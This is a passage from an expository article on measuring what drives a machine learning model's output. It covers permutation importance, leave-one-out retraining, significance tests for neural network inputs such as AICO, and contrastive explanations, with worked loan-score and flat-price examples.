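# Measuring what drives a machine learning model's output: significance tests for inputs and contrastive explanations

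## What is being explained, and the questions people ask

A machine learning model is a rule that turns information about a case into an output, such as a price, a probability or a score. A computer derives the rule from past cases, and the rule is often too complicated for anyone to see how it works. Banks use these models to judge who will repay a loan, and insurers use them to set premiums. The people who build the models, approve them or are affected by them want to know which pieces of information drive the output, and why a case got one outcome rather than another.

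Researchers have developed several kinds of methods in response. Importance scores rank inputs by how much they matter over many cases, and significance tests check whether a measured effect is larger than chance would produce. Attributions divide a single prediction into amounts credited to each input. Contrastive explanations give only the factors that led to the actual outcome rather than a particular alternative, and counterfactual explanations state which changes would have produced a different outcome.

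These methods often disagree, usually without any error in calculation. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes an analyst who predicts daily bike rentals from 12 facts about each day, then ranks those facts with two standard importance scores. Both scores place temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since records began among the top six, but in different orders. One score measures how much worse the predictions get when the analyst shuffles one fact's values across the days, and the other measures how much worse they get when the analyst retrains the model without that fact. These are different questions, and someone who asks "what drives the output?" could mean either of them or one of several others.

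### Models, losses and chance

In the bike example, each fact about a day is an input (also called a feature, variable or covariate). A learning procedure uses a training set of past days, with their inputs and true rental counts, and adjusts a rule until its predictions are close to those counts. The resulting rule, called the fitted model, no longer changes, so the same inputs always give the same output.

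A loss measures how wrong a prediction is. If the model predicts 4,000 rentals and people rent 4,500 bikes, the squared-error loss is 500 × 500, or 250,000. A model can do well on its training cases by more or less memorising them, so analysts average the loss over a test set of cases they kept out of training. In Ewald and colleagues' example, the square root of that average was 623 rentals a day.

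A test set is only a sample, though, and a different sample would give somewhat different numbers. Suppose an analyst replaces every day's wind speed with one standard value and the average loss goes up by 2 percent. That rise might be due to chance. A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, here that wind speed has no effect on the loss, and computes a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis holds. A p-value of 0.03 means that a useless input would produce a rise at least this large in about 3 samples out of 100. It does not mean that wind speed has a 3 percent chance of being useless. It also does not measure the size of the effect, since with enough test cases even a trivial effect will have a tiny p-value. Testing many inputs at once makes false alarms more likely, as *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on a software package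 for such tests, points out. Twenty useless inputs, each tested against a threshold of 0.05, will produce one false alarm on average.

Explanations also differ in scope. Jung and Bracke (2019), writing on the Bank of England's staff blog, contrast a customer who wants to know why the interest rate on one mortgage is high with a manager who wants to know how the credit-risk model works in general. To answer the general question, they fitted a model to data on 6 million UK mortgages, explained thousands of individual cases and averaged the results. Such an average helps the manager but can be nearly useless to the customer.

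### A loan score worked by hand

Take an invented lender whose fitted model is short enough to write out:

Score = 650 + (income − 50) − (utilisation − 30) − 30 × missed payments − 0.5 × (utilisation − 30) × missed payments

Income is in thousands. Utilisation is the percentage of available credit that an applicant is using. The lender approves anyone who scores 640 or more. One applicant has an income of 40, a utilisation of 50 and one missed payment.

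| Part of the formula | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | | 650 |
| Income | 40 − 50 | −10 |
| Utilisation | −(50 − 30) | −20 |
| Missed payments | −30 × 1 | −30 |
| Utilisation and missed payments together | −0.5 × 20 × 1 | −10 |
| Score | | 580 |

The applicant is 60 points short, and the lender refuses the loan.

The starting score of 650 is the score of an imaginary person with an income of 50, a utilisation of 30 and a clean record. These are the reference values against which the formula measures everyone else.

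The last deduction is an interaction: the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Each extra percentage point of utilisation lowers the score by 1 point with a clean record and by 1.5 points after one missed payment. Equivalently, a missed payment lowers the score by 30 points at 30% utilisation and by 40 points at 50%. The ten points in that row result from the two inputs together, and much of the disagreement between explanation methods is about how to assign them.

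The formula also shows that an input can have a large effect on a few people but a small average effect. If 2 applicants in 100 have a missed payment, and both have a utilisation of 30, missed payments lower those two applicants' scores by 30 points each and the average score by 0.6 points.

### Five questions in one phrase

Someone who asks what drives the output may mean any of the following.

1. Does the fitted model rely on this input?
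2. Does the input carry information about the real outcome that the other inputs lack?
3. How much of this one prediction is due to the input?
4. Why did this outcome occur rather than another?
5. What change would have altered the outcome?

A model can rely on an input that adds no information beyond the other inputs. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives the clearest example, a model that averages two identical inputs. If the lender stored utilisation in two columns and the formula used half of each, changing one column alone would move the score, so the model relies on that column. But both columns hold the same information, so the lender could delete either one, retrain the model, and lose no accuracy.

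An input can look important even when it is statistically independent of the outcome. Ewald and colleagues construct an example in which a model subtracts one copy of such an input from another. The copies cancel, so the prediction is always zero, and the average loss is 1. Shuffling one copy stops them from cancelling and raises the loss to 3, so the input appears to matter a lot by this measure. The example is contrived, but near-duplicate columns are not rare in business data, and the same mechanism can have a weaker effect there.

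Retraining a model can change which inputs it relies on. If two columns are identical, one training run may put all the weight on the first and the next run may put it all on the second. *xplainfi* therefore distinguishes an input's importance to one fixed model from its importance to the learning procedure, which analysts usually measure by refitting the model on different samples. Someone auditing the model now in use needs the first measure, while someone deciding whether to keep paying for a data source probably needs the second.

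The words "that the other inputs lack" also matter, because they separate two questions. A doctor may ask which of several blood markers are associated with a disease, or whether one marker is worth measuring when the others are already known. The answer to one question doesn't settle the other. If the outcome is whether two fair coin tosses differ, each coin alone gives no information about it, but the two together determine it. With house prices, the number of rooms and the floor area carry much of the same information, so each can be related to price yet add little to the other. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, argue that any importance score should, at a minimum, be zero exactly when an input adds nothing to the rest. That seems right for learning about the housing market, but it is the wrong requirement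 for an auditor who must find out what a given fitted model does with an applicant's postcode, because the model may rely on the postcode whether or not it adds anything.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found this divide in a model of five-year mortality that uses age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. They computed two versions of Shapley values, which average an input's effect over every order in which inputs can be added. One version gave body mass index no credit, while the other gave it some because it is correlated with inputs that the model does use. Chen and colleagues defend both versions, but for different people. A refused loan applicant needs an answer that is true to the bank's model, while a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares about the world and little about the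 model.

How much a model relies on an input over many cases does not show how much that input affected a single case either. The loan formula relies heavily on missed payments, but they take nothing off the score of an applicant who has none. For the applicant on 580, the amount depends on which input is changed first, and both answers are correct. Removing the missed payment first raises the score from 580 to 620, a difference of 40 points. If utilisation is lowered to 30 first, the score rises to 610, and removing the missed payment then adds only 30 points.

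The comparison matters as much as the order. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), a simulation study, compared one applicant with passing applicants whose revolving credit utilisation averaged 53 percent. The applicant's revolving credit (credit cards and similar borrowing) received an attribution of −0.07, close to zero. On a different measure, the evidence that the input contributes when the others are known, it scored 1.05, clearly against the applicant.

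Now suppose the refused applicant has a neighbour who also earns 40, with a utilisation of 30 and no missed payments. The neighbour scores exactly 640 and gets the loan. If the applicant asks "Why was I refused when my neighbour was not?", income is not part of the answer because they both earn 40, even though income took ten points off the score in the table. According to *Human-friendly Explanations*, a textbook chapter that draws on research in the humanities and social sciences, most everyday why-questions have this form. People compare what happened (the fact) with the alternative they had in mind (the foil), and want to hear one or two differences. The chapter makes an exception for people who are debugging a model or are legally required to list every factor, because they need the full account.

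Comparing two people doesn't show which of their differences would have been enough to change the decision. The neighbour differs from the applicant in both utilisation and missed payments. With a utilisation of 10, the applicant would have scored 640 and got the loan, even with the missed payment still on file. Without the missed payment, but with everything else unchanged, the score would have been 620 and the lender would have refused again, even though the missed payment is the largest single deduction in the table. Nobody can undo a past missed payment anyway.

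People switch from one question about a model to another without noticing. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a credit-limit decision. Participants generally understood what an explanation showed, but when they wanted information it did not contain, they often made up an answer and took it for part of the explanation. Some looked at a curve of how the prediction changes with one input and took it to show how important that input was. Nine interviews are too few to establish how common the error is, but it felt natural to the participants who made it.

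### The model's behaviour and causes in the world

None of the five answers shows what causes the real-world outcome. In the loan formula, cutting utilisation from 50 to 10 adds 60 points. An applicant who made that cut by borrowing from a relative to pay down credit cards would gain those points but owe as much as before. The formula cannot show whether that person has become more likely to repay.

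A test can also miss a real cause. Raskutti and colleagues describe a chain in which one thing affects a second, and the second alone determines the outcome. In lending, for example, losing a job can lead to missed payments, which lead to default. If job loss acts only through missed payments, a model that already has the payment record gains nothing from knowing about the job. A test of whether job loss adds information will correctly find that it doesn't, but an analyst would be wrong to conclude that job loss doesn't contribute to default.

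*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports a similar case in a credit-risk model with 17 inputs. A record of earlier default ranked sixteenth, although it had one of the largest weights in a simpler linear model built on the same data. It ranked low because the more complex model could take the signal from the loan grade, an internal rating that already reflects the borrower's credit history. A refusal letter that left out the earlier default might describe the model accurately and still mislead the borrower about the decision.

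Raskutti and colleagues prove that when an input's values are assigned at random, as in a clinical trial, the input is associated with the outcome if and only if it affects the outcome. This condition does not hold for income in lending, since applicants' incomes are not assigned at random.

### Who asks which question

Official definitions of explainability suit different people's questions. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) note in *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, that US regulators define it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, which a model builder would recognise. The OECD's definition starts from the people affected by an outcome and what they can understand, which would be more familiar to a customer.

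Inside a firm, the builder mostly asks about reliance and information, such as which inputs the model uses, which are redundant, and whether one of them is an error in the data. The validator, who checks the model and should be independent of the builder, also asks about reliance, but with suspicion. The Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators issued the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* in April 2026. Under this guidance, validation includes examining a model's design and assumptions and comparing its outputs with actual outcomes, and managers are expected to question methods and assumptions, particularly when results surprise them. A manager therefore often asks how the model behaves in general after seeing a particular case that looked odd.

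Front-line employees and customers deal with individual cases. *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk* (Davis, Lo and colleagues, 2023) matched explanation methods to different users, using a data set of home-equity credit lines. Loan companies got reasons for each prediction, and loan officers could look up comparable past borrowers. Applicants got suggested changes that would turn the model's refusal into an approval, and the method found suggestions for 99 percent of the people in the test set. That figure doesn't measure whether applicants could have made those changes.

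To collect users' questions more systematically, *Questioning the AI* (2020) introduced a question bank that links methods of explanation to questions such as why, why not, what if and how to get a different result. Its nine categories are useful for planning, but their origin is a weakness. According to *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023), they are based partly on interviews with 20 design practitioners at IBM, who drew on their experience with users to report what users want.

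A person's job title does not determine their question either. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites interviews by Hoffman and colleagues in which people took the viewpoints of other roles at different times. For example, a branch manager about to face an angry applicant has the same question as the applicant, and a ranking of inputs averaged over thousands of loans will not answer it.

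## Ranking inputs by how much accuracy depends on them

To rank a model's inputs, analysts usually start by measuring how much less accurate its predictions become without the information in each input. They remove that information by shuffling the input's values, shuffling them only among similar cases, or retraining the model without the input.

### Shuffling and retraining

Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, relies on shuffling. The analyst runs the fitted model on the test set and records the average loss. The analyst then shuffles one column, so that each case gets that input's value from some other case, and runs the same model again. The score is the rise in the average loss:

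Permutation importance = average L(y, f(x′ⱼ, x₋ⱼ)) − average L(y, f(xⱼ, x₋ⱼ))

Here f is the fitted model, L the loss, y the true outcome, xⱼ the input in question, x′ⱼ its shuffled value, and x₋ⱼ all the other inputs.

Suppose a model predicts a flat's price, in thousands, as 3 times its floor area, and the test set has four flats. The table shows two possible shuffles of the floor areas.

| Floor area | True price | Prediction | After one shuffle | After another |
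|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 130 | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| 60 | 170 | 180 | 120 | 240 |
| 80 | 250 | 240 | 300 | 180 |
| 100 | 290 | 300 | 240 | 120 |
| Average squared error | | 100 | 2,500 | 16,900 |

One shuffle gives floor area a score of 2,400 and the other gives it 16,800. Analysts therefore shuffle several times and average the scores. With thousands of cases, the scores vary much less between shuffles.

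Shuffling an input also destroys its joint effects with other inputs, according to lecture slides from SLDS-LMU, a statistics group at LMU Munich. In the loan formula, the joint deduction for utilisation and missed payments would count towards both inputs' scores, so the scores would not add up to a meaningful total.

Conditional permutation restricts the shuffling to similar cases. A one-room flat can get the floor area of another one-room flat but not that of a penthouse. The formula is the same, except that x′ⱼ comes from cases with the same values of x₋ⱼ. Few cases match on all the other inputs, so the analyst has to approximate. One way is to sort cases into bins and shuffle within each bin. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes another, which is to predict the input from the other inputs, shuffle the prediction errors across cases, and add them back to the predictions.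 This works if the errors are unrelated to the other inputs, but often they aren't.

Leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, deletes the column and trains a new model, f₋ⱼ, on what remains:

LOCO = average L(y, f₋ⱼ(x₋ⱼ)) − average L(y, f(xⱼ, x₋ⱼ))

For a model with p inputs and R shuffles of each, the costs are as follows.

| Method | Runs on the test set | Retrainings | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1 + p × R | 0 | None |
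| Conditional permutation | 1 + p × R | 0 | Modelling each input from the others |
| LOCO | 1 + p | p | None |

For the 12 inputs in the bike rental example, 50 shuffles of each would take 601 runs, while LOCO would take 13 runs and 12 retrainings. Retraining a model usually takes far more computation than running it. If training involves chance, the analyst should repeat each retraining, which multiplies the computation.

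### The scores that tree models print

Software for tree models often prints an importance score without this work. A decision tree sorts cases into groups with yes-or-no questions such as "is income above 40?", and a random forest averages the predictions of many trees. *midr* (Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa, 2025) defines the built-in score for an input as the total reduction in impurity from the questions about that input. Impurity is how mixed the outcomes are within a group.

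This score is a poor substitute, partly because it is biased toward inputs with many distinct values. Such an input offers many places to split, and one of them is likely to separate the training cases well by luck. A customer number can therefore outrank a yes-or-no input that matters. *Permutation feature importance*, a guide in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, warns of this bias and adds that the built-in score can credit inputs that do not help predict unseen cases. Computing permutation importance on a test set avoids the second problem.

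### Two identical inputs

The difference between the scores is clearest when two inputs are identical. Suppose the outcome is X1 plus random noise, and X2 is a copy of X1. X1 has a variance of 1, meaning that its average squared distance from its mean is 1. Shuffling replaces each X1 with an unrelated value, X1′. Because X1 and X1′ are unrelated, their average squared difference is the sum of their variances, 1 + 1 = 2.

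A fitted model might predict 0.5 × X1 + 0.5 × X2. On real cases this equals X1, so the model's only error is the noise. Shuffling X1 changes the prediction by 0.5 × (X1′ − X1). This change is unrelated to the noise, so the average squared error rises by the average square of the change, which is 0.5² × 2 = 0.5. The same calculation gives X2 a score of 0.5.

A model that uses only X1 is just as accurate. Shuffling X1 in this model changes the prediction by the full X1′ − X1 and raises the loss by 2, while shuffling X2 has no effect.

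If the analyst instead deletes X1 and retrains, the new model can use X2, and its only error is still the noise. The LOCO score for X1 is therefore 0, and by the same reasoning so is the score for X2. If the analyst deletes both inputs, the model can do no better than predict the average outcome, and the loss rises by the variance of X1, which is 1.

| Procedure | X1 | X2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
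| Shuffling, model that averages X1 and X2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Shuffling, model that uses X1 alone | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Leaving out and retraining | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two shuffling rows show whether a particular fitted model relies on an input. An auditor needs those numbers because a fault in the X1 column would harm both models, one more than the other. The retraining row shows whether an input carries information that the others lack, and neither input does. A firm paying for both columns could therefore cancel either one, but not necessarily both. Conditional permutation also gives zero for each input, since all cases with the same X2 have the same X1 and shuffling among them changes nothing.

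Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove the general rule that for linear models fitted by least squares, the expected permutation importance is 2 × coefficient² × variance. A model that predicts 2 × X1 − X2 therefore gives X1 a score of 8 and X2 a score of 2. Yet it makes the same prediction as the other two models on every real case, because the three models differ only when X1 and X2 have different values. That never happens in the data but happens often after shuffling. Inputs that are nearly identical have the same problem. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) points out that when a model uses two correlated inputs, their permutation scores need not shrink as the correlation approaches 1.

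### Judging impossible cases

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021) trace misleading scores to extrapolation, or predicting for cases far from any in the training data. If a model's inputs include sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column makes men as likely as women to be listed as pregnant. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) repeats other examples from earlier work, such as retired children and people who left high school before they were born. The training data contain nobody like this, so the predictions depend on how the learning method happens to extrapolate.

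Hooker and Mentch tested how correlation between inputs affects these rankings by simulating an outcome from ten inputs with known coefficients. Five inputs had a coefficient of 1, and two of those five were strongly correlated with each other. In random forests and neural networks trained on 2,000 cases, ranking inputs by shuffling placed the correlated pair above the other three, and often above an input with a coefficient of 1.2. The rankings matched the coefficients when all the inputs were independent or when the fitted model was linear.

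A smaller simulation shows how this happens. The outcome depended on x1 alone, but x2 was correlated with it. Where there were training cases, x2 had little effect on the random forest's predictions. There were almost no cases with high x1 and low x2, so each tree's prediction there was an average of distant cases. Those cases had high values of both inputs in some trees and low values of both in others. Changing x2 therefore changed the forest's prediction, and x2 appeared to have an effect that it does not have. Neural networks failed in a different way. The predictions of 100 networks trained on data of this kind varied much more from network to network in the empty regions than where the data lay.

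The distortion can be very large. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with interaction terms to a data set of Boston house values. Without any inputs, predicting the average value for every house would give a squared-error loss of about 84. Shuffling one input, a measure of residential zoning, raised the model's loss by about 220, making it much worse than that baseline. When they restricted the shuffling to more realistic values, zoning's score fell to 0.72, and property tax and access to highways became the top inputs. A random forest on the same data showed little distortion, probably because its predictions are averages of training outcomes and cannot leave their range.

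### The remedies and their price

Retraining avoids the problem because the new model only has to make predictions for real cases. Analysts can either delete the column or shuffle it before retraining. Shuffling keeps the number of inputs the same, which allows a fairer statistical comparison. Both methods require at least one training run per input. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) mentions a gene-expression data set with 12,600 inputs, for which that many training runs would be impractical.

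Conditional permutation avoids retraining but needs a good model of how the inputs depend on each other. Binning works when an input is related to one or two others. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) explains that with many related inputs, the bins must be wide to contain enough cases, so permuting within them produces unrealistic combinations again. The score can also depend heavily on the method used to generate realistic values. When Borgonovo and colleagues used a second method for the Boston regression, the zoning score was 54 instead of 0.72.

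Foote and Krizanc suggest checking first whether ordinary shuffling is safe. Their test, for random forests, measures how far each shuffled case lies from the training cases that determine its prediction, and compares that distance with the distance after shuffling a column of random numbers. In one simulation with six correlated inputs and two independent ones, ordinary shuffling ranked the independent inputs last, while conditional permutation ranked them first. The test flagged the six correlated inputs. The test stops working when there are many inputs, because all cases then lie far from each other.

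Zhu and Apley propose moving each input in small steps instead of shuffling it. They divide the input's range into short intervals, measure how the prediction changes across each interval for the cases in it, and add up these changes along paths through the data. The method evaluates the model only on cases close to real ones and needs no retraining. Borgonovo and colleagues built two different scores from the same basic idea. One was far from the values they considered correct, and both depended on the choice of intervals.

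### Disagreement about the right answer

Conditional permutation and retraining lower the scores of correlated inputs even when the model relies on them heavily. A worked example in *xplainfi* shows the size of the effect. The outcome is 2 × x1 + x3 plus noise. Another input, x2, has a correlation of 0.8 with x1 but no effect of its own, and x4 is irrelevant. Random forests gave these scores:

| Input | Permutation | Conditional permutation |
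|---|---|---|
| x1 | 6.67 | 3.06 |
| x2 | 0.152 | 0.004 |
| x3 | 1.82 | 1.87 |
| x4 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The score of x3, which is independent of the other inputs, hardly changes. The score of x2 falls nearly to zero, as it should for an input with no effect. But the score of x1 falls by more than half, although its effect on the outcome is the same in both columns. Knowing x2 leaves only 1 − 0.8² = 36 percent of the variance of x1 unexplained, and conditional permutation measures only that part.

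Zhu and Apley consider this understatement just as concerning as extrapolation. In a linear model, the conditional score is proportional to coefficient² × (1 − correlation²), so it falls to zero as the correlation approaches 1. Suppose three inputs each have a variance of 1. Two of them have coefficients of 1 and a correlation of 0.99 with each other, while the third is independent and has a coefficient of 0.2. The third input scores about twice as high as either of the others. That ranking would mislead a firm that plans to change the first two inputs separately, for example by raising prices without the advertising that used to accompany every price rise.

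The two camps disagree about the correct answer in the same simulation. Hooker and Mentch judged rankings in their ten-input example against the coefficients, so the two correlated inputs should tie with the three others that have a coefficient of 1. Borgonovo and colleagues reused the example but took the conditional score as the truth, and each correlated input then scores 0.033, while an input with half its coefficient scores 0.044. Neither standard is wrong, so whether a method passes can depend on which one is used.

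Reyero Lobo and colleagues try to settle such disputes by asking what each score would measure with unlimited data and the best possible predictor. They prove that under squared-error loss, LOCO, which retrains the model without the input, measures the same quantity as half the conditional permutation score, although many textbooks and surveys group the methods by procedure and treat shuffling and retraining as different in kind. Suppose the best prediction still has a variance of V when the other inputs are known. A retrained model can do no better than predict the mean, which adds V to the expected squared error. Conditional permutation instead draws another prediction at random from the same distribution, which adds 2V because the squared difference between two independent draws averages 2V.

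Reyero Lobo and colleagues also show that, for the best possible predictor, an input's ordinary permutation importance is zero exactly when the input adds no predictive information beyond the others. The best predictor doesn't use such an input, so shuffling it doesn't reduce accuracy. They thus challenge the common view, shared by Ewald and colleagues, that links permutation importance to whether an input is associated with the outcome when the other inputs are ignored.

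This result is useful to scientists but less reassuring to someone examining one fitted model. It assumes that no input is an exact function of the others, which excludes the example of identical inputs. Real models also fall short of the best possible predictor, as the score of 0.152 for x2 shows. Conditional permutation is safer here because, when an input adds nothing, only the model or the replacement needs to be right. A realistic replacement is as good as the original input, so the loss stays the same on average even for a poor model. If the model already ignores the input, even a poor replacement doesn't change the loss.

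### Practical choices

Before ranking inputs, the analyst should check that the model predicts well on held-out data. An input that scores low in a bad model could be very important in a good one, according to the scikit-learn documentation.

The loss should match the decision that the model supports. If a lender only approves or refuses, an input can shift many scores without moving anyone across the threshold of 640. That input will look important under squared error but useless under a count of wrong decisions. Analysts also have to choose whether to report the rise in loss or the ratio of the loss after shuffling to the loss before. In one shuffle of x1 in the *xplainfi* example, the loss rose from 0.07 to 6.50. The ratio is about 94, mostly because the original loss was so small.

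Ten repeats are a reasonable start, and the *xplainfi* benchmarks used 50. More are needed if the ranking still changes from one set of shuffles to the next. But repeats only remove the noise from shuffling. To see how much the scores depend on the training sample, the analyst has to retrain the model on several samples, and *xplainfi* gives a warning if there are fewer than 10. Even with retraining, the scores don't come with valid p-values, because ordinary t-tests do not work on them (*Semi-knockoffs*, 2026).

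Related inputs should also get a joint score. The analyst either shuffles them together, so that each case gets the whole set of values from one other case, or deletes them all and retrains the model. Hooker and Mentch call removing or shuffling pairs together and then retraining the most reliable check they know for correlated inputs. The joint score can't be calculated from the individual ones. With two identical inputs, for example, only the joint LOCO score of 1 shows that the information matters. However, a joint score doesn't show how much each input in the group contributes, and shuffling a group can still create impossible cases if its members are related to inputs outside it.

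Test data are usually the better choice for computing importance scores. The scores are built from the loss, so the usual reason for judging a model on unseen cases applies to them too, as SLDS-LMU's *PFI*, a chapter in a seminar book, points out. Scores from training data can still help to diagnose a model, because they show what it has learned to use, including accidental patterns. If an input scores high on the training cases and near zero on the test cases, the model has probably memorised it, and it may help to retrain without that input.

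## Testing whether a fitted model relies on an input

Permutation importance and LOCO give every input a score, but they don't show whether a small score is just due to chance. In linear regression, analysts have long used the t-test for this. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. Suppose a regression of flat prices gives floor area a coefficient of 3 with a standard error of 1, so the estimate typically varies by about 1 from sample to sample. The t-statistic is the coefficient divided by its standard error, or 3. If floor area had no effect, a t-statistic above 2 or below -2 would occur only about 5 percent of the time in a large sample, so the analyst rejects the null hypothesis that the true coefficient is zero.

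A neural network has no such coefficient. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies a curved function to the result, so a network with one layer of 25 hidden units has 25 weights for each input. Swapping two units reorders the weights without changing any prediction, so a test of any single weight would mean little. The effect of an input can also vary from case to case, as the effect of utilisation does in the loan formula.

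Fitting a linear model to the same data and testing its coefficients doesn't help either. Horel and Giesecke (2020), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, simulated an outcome from eight inputs, each between −1 and 1. The first input, x1, entered as a square, x4 as a cosine, two pairs through products, and x7 linearly with a coefficient of 0.1, while x8 had no effect. The t-test detected x7 in all 250 data sets but flagged the six inputs with curved or joint effects only 5 to 10 percent of the time, little more than chance. It usually missed x1, for example, because the square of x1 rises on both sides of zero, so the best straight line through it is flat.

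### Tests based on slopes

The nearest thing to a coefficient in a network is a slope, the rate at which the prediction changes when one input moves slightly and the others stay fixed. Horel and Giesecke square this slope at each case and average the squares:

Gradient statistic for input j = average of (∂f/∂xⱼ)²

The general definition is a weighted average of the squared slope, so an analyst can make some regions of the data count more. Squaring stops positive and negative slopes from cancelling. For example, the slope of x1² is 2 × x1, which averages zero over the range, but its square averages 4/3, or about 1.33. The fitted network gave 1.31. For x7, whose slope is 0.1, the statistic should be 0.1² = 0.01, and the network gave 0.0101.

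The irrelevant input x8 scored 0.0000042 instead of zero because a network always picks up a little noise. A test therefore has to establish how large the score of a useless input can get by chance. Horel and Giesecke derive this for a network whose number of hidden units grows with the number of training cases. With enough data, the network's remaining error behaves like a random function, and the statistic for a useless input behaves like the average squared slope of that function. Under some further conditions, the limiting distribution is a mixture of chi-square distributions, which describe the squares of normally distributed variables. The proof covers only networks with a single hidden layer, because it requires a bound on how varied the network's possible functions are, and the bounds available for deeper networks were too loose.

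The test's results depend on how the cut-off is calculated from this theory. Horel and Giesecke tried two approximations of the limiting distribution, both with a threshold of 5 percent. With the first, which builds the distribution from a series of waves, the test flagged x8 in 35 percent of the data sets. With the second, which uses 500 random networks to represent all possible functions, it never flagged x8. The test detected the seven real inputs every time with both approximations.

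In *Asset Pricing with Neural Networks*, Fallahgoul, Franstianto and Lin (2020) extended the test to networks with several layers. Their proof requires smooth activation functions (the functions that hidden units apply to their inputs), which excludes the popular ReLU function because it has a kink. They found that only a few of about 800 predictors of stock returns were significant, and that no macroeconomic predictor was significant at the 1 percent level.

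Mandel and Barnett, in *Permutation-Based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks*, avoid the limiting distribution. They compute the same average squared slope, then shuffle the input's column in the training data, train a new network and compute the statistic again. They repeat this 500 times, and the p-value is the share of the new statistics at least as large as the original. This works for any network with computable slopes, but testing every input of a 12-input model would take 6,000 retrainings.

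The method also assumes that the input under test is unrelated to the others. Mandel and Barnett measured how often it flagged a useless input at a threshold of 5 percent. The rate was 5 percent with independent inputs, 9 percent when correlations averaged 0.13 in size, and 32 percent when they averaged 0.60. Shuffling breaks the link between the input and the others. The rate probably rises because a network can easily learn to ignore a shuffled column but may give some weight to a useless column that resembles a useful one.

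### Masking one input at a time

The theory behind Horel and Giesecke's slope test concerns the true relationship that a network approaches with unlimited data, and the p-value in Mandel and Barnett's slope test depends on hundreds of networks that nobody will use. An auditor, however, has one fixed model. The auditor can find out whether its output ever responds to an input by changing the input, which takes no statistics. It is harder to determine whether the model's use of the input improves its predictions on new cases.

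*AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2026) introduces a test of whether a fitted model relies on an input. The name is short for "add-in covariates". Horel works for the lender Upstart, which might use the method commercially, according to the paper's disclosure. The code is public.

The test masks an input by replacing its true value with a reference value, without retraining the model. For a continuous input, the reference value is normally the mean in the training data. For a categorical input, it is the most common value other than the case's own, so a yes-or-no input always flips to the opposite answer. The effect of the input on one test case is the change in loss:

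Effect = loss with the input masked − loss with its true value

Suppose a model predicts a flat's price as 3 times its floor area, and the average floor area in the training data was 70. Masking replaces each flat's floor area with that average, so the model predicts 210 for every flat.

| Floor area | True price | Squared error, true area | Squared error, masked | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 130 | 100 | 6,400 | 6,300 |
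| 60 | 170 | 100 | 1,600 | 1,500 |
| 80 | 250 | 100 | 1,600 | 1,500 |
| 100 | 290 | 100 | 6,400 | 6,300 |

All four effects are positive, and their median is 3,900. The null hypothesis is that the median effect in the population is zero or less, which would mean that masking the input does not make the typical prediction worse. Four flats are too few to reject it, because all four effects would be positive one time in 16 even if positive and negative effects were equally likely.

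In the conditional form of AICO, the analyst masks only the input under test and keeps all others at their true values. In the stand-alone form, the analyst masks every input, restores one, and measures how much the loss falls. The stand-alone form can miss interactions. Suppose part of an outcome is 2 × x4 × x5, and both inputs have a mean of zero. If x5 is masked at its mean, the product is zero whatever the value of x4, so restoring x4 does not reduce the loss. In Giesecke and colleagues' main simulation, the stand-alone form never detected such a pair, while the conditional form detected it every time.

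The name "conditional" is easy to misread, because AICO's usual reference value does not depend on the other inputs, unlike the replacement values in conditional permutation. If a model averages two identical inputs, masking either one makes the predictions worse, so the test flags both.

### A sign test by hand

AICO counts the positive effects, regardless of their size. If the median is exactly zero, each effect is as likely to be positive as negative, and the count behaves like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses.

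Suppose masking an input raises the loss in 61 of 100 test cases. A fair coin gives 61 or more heads in 100 tosses with a probability of about 0.018, so the result is significant at the 5 percent level. The calculation is exact for any number of cases and any continuous distribution of effects, but it requires independent test cases that were not used in training. Effects of exactly zero violate the assumption of a continuous distribution. Giesecke and colleagues count them as not positive, which makes the test more conservative.

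Because the count is a whole number, no fixed cut-off gives a false-alarm rate of exactly 5 percent. Rejecting at 59 or more gives 4.4 percent, and at 58 or more, 6.7 percent. Giesecke and colleagues therefore use a randomised test, which always rejects at 59 or more and rejects at exactly 58 about one time in four. The p-value becomes an interval, running from the probability of a count higher than the observed one to the probability of a count at least as high. For 61 positive effects the interval is 0.0105 to 0.0176, entirely below 0.05. For 58 it is 0.044 to 0.067, which includes 0.05, so the evidence is equivocal.

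Few managers would accept a decision about a model if the decision depended on a random draw. The analyst can instead report the interval and leave an equivocal result unresolved. With thousands of test cases, the interval is usually too narrow to matter.

A confidence interval for the median comes from the same coin-toss probabilities. The analyst sorts the 100 effects from lowest to highest. The range from the 40th to the 61st contains the true median with about 96 percent probability. If 61 effects are positive, the 40th is the smallest positive one, so the whole interval lies above zero. Each such interval describes a single input. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) addresses whether the set of top-ranked inputs and their order are stable.

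### Testing twenty inputs

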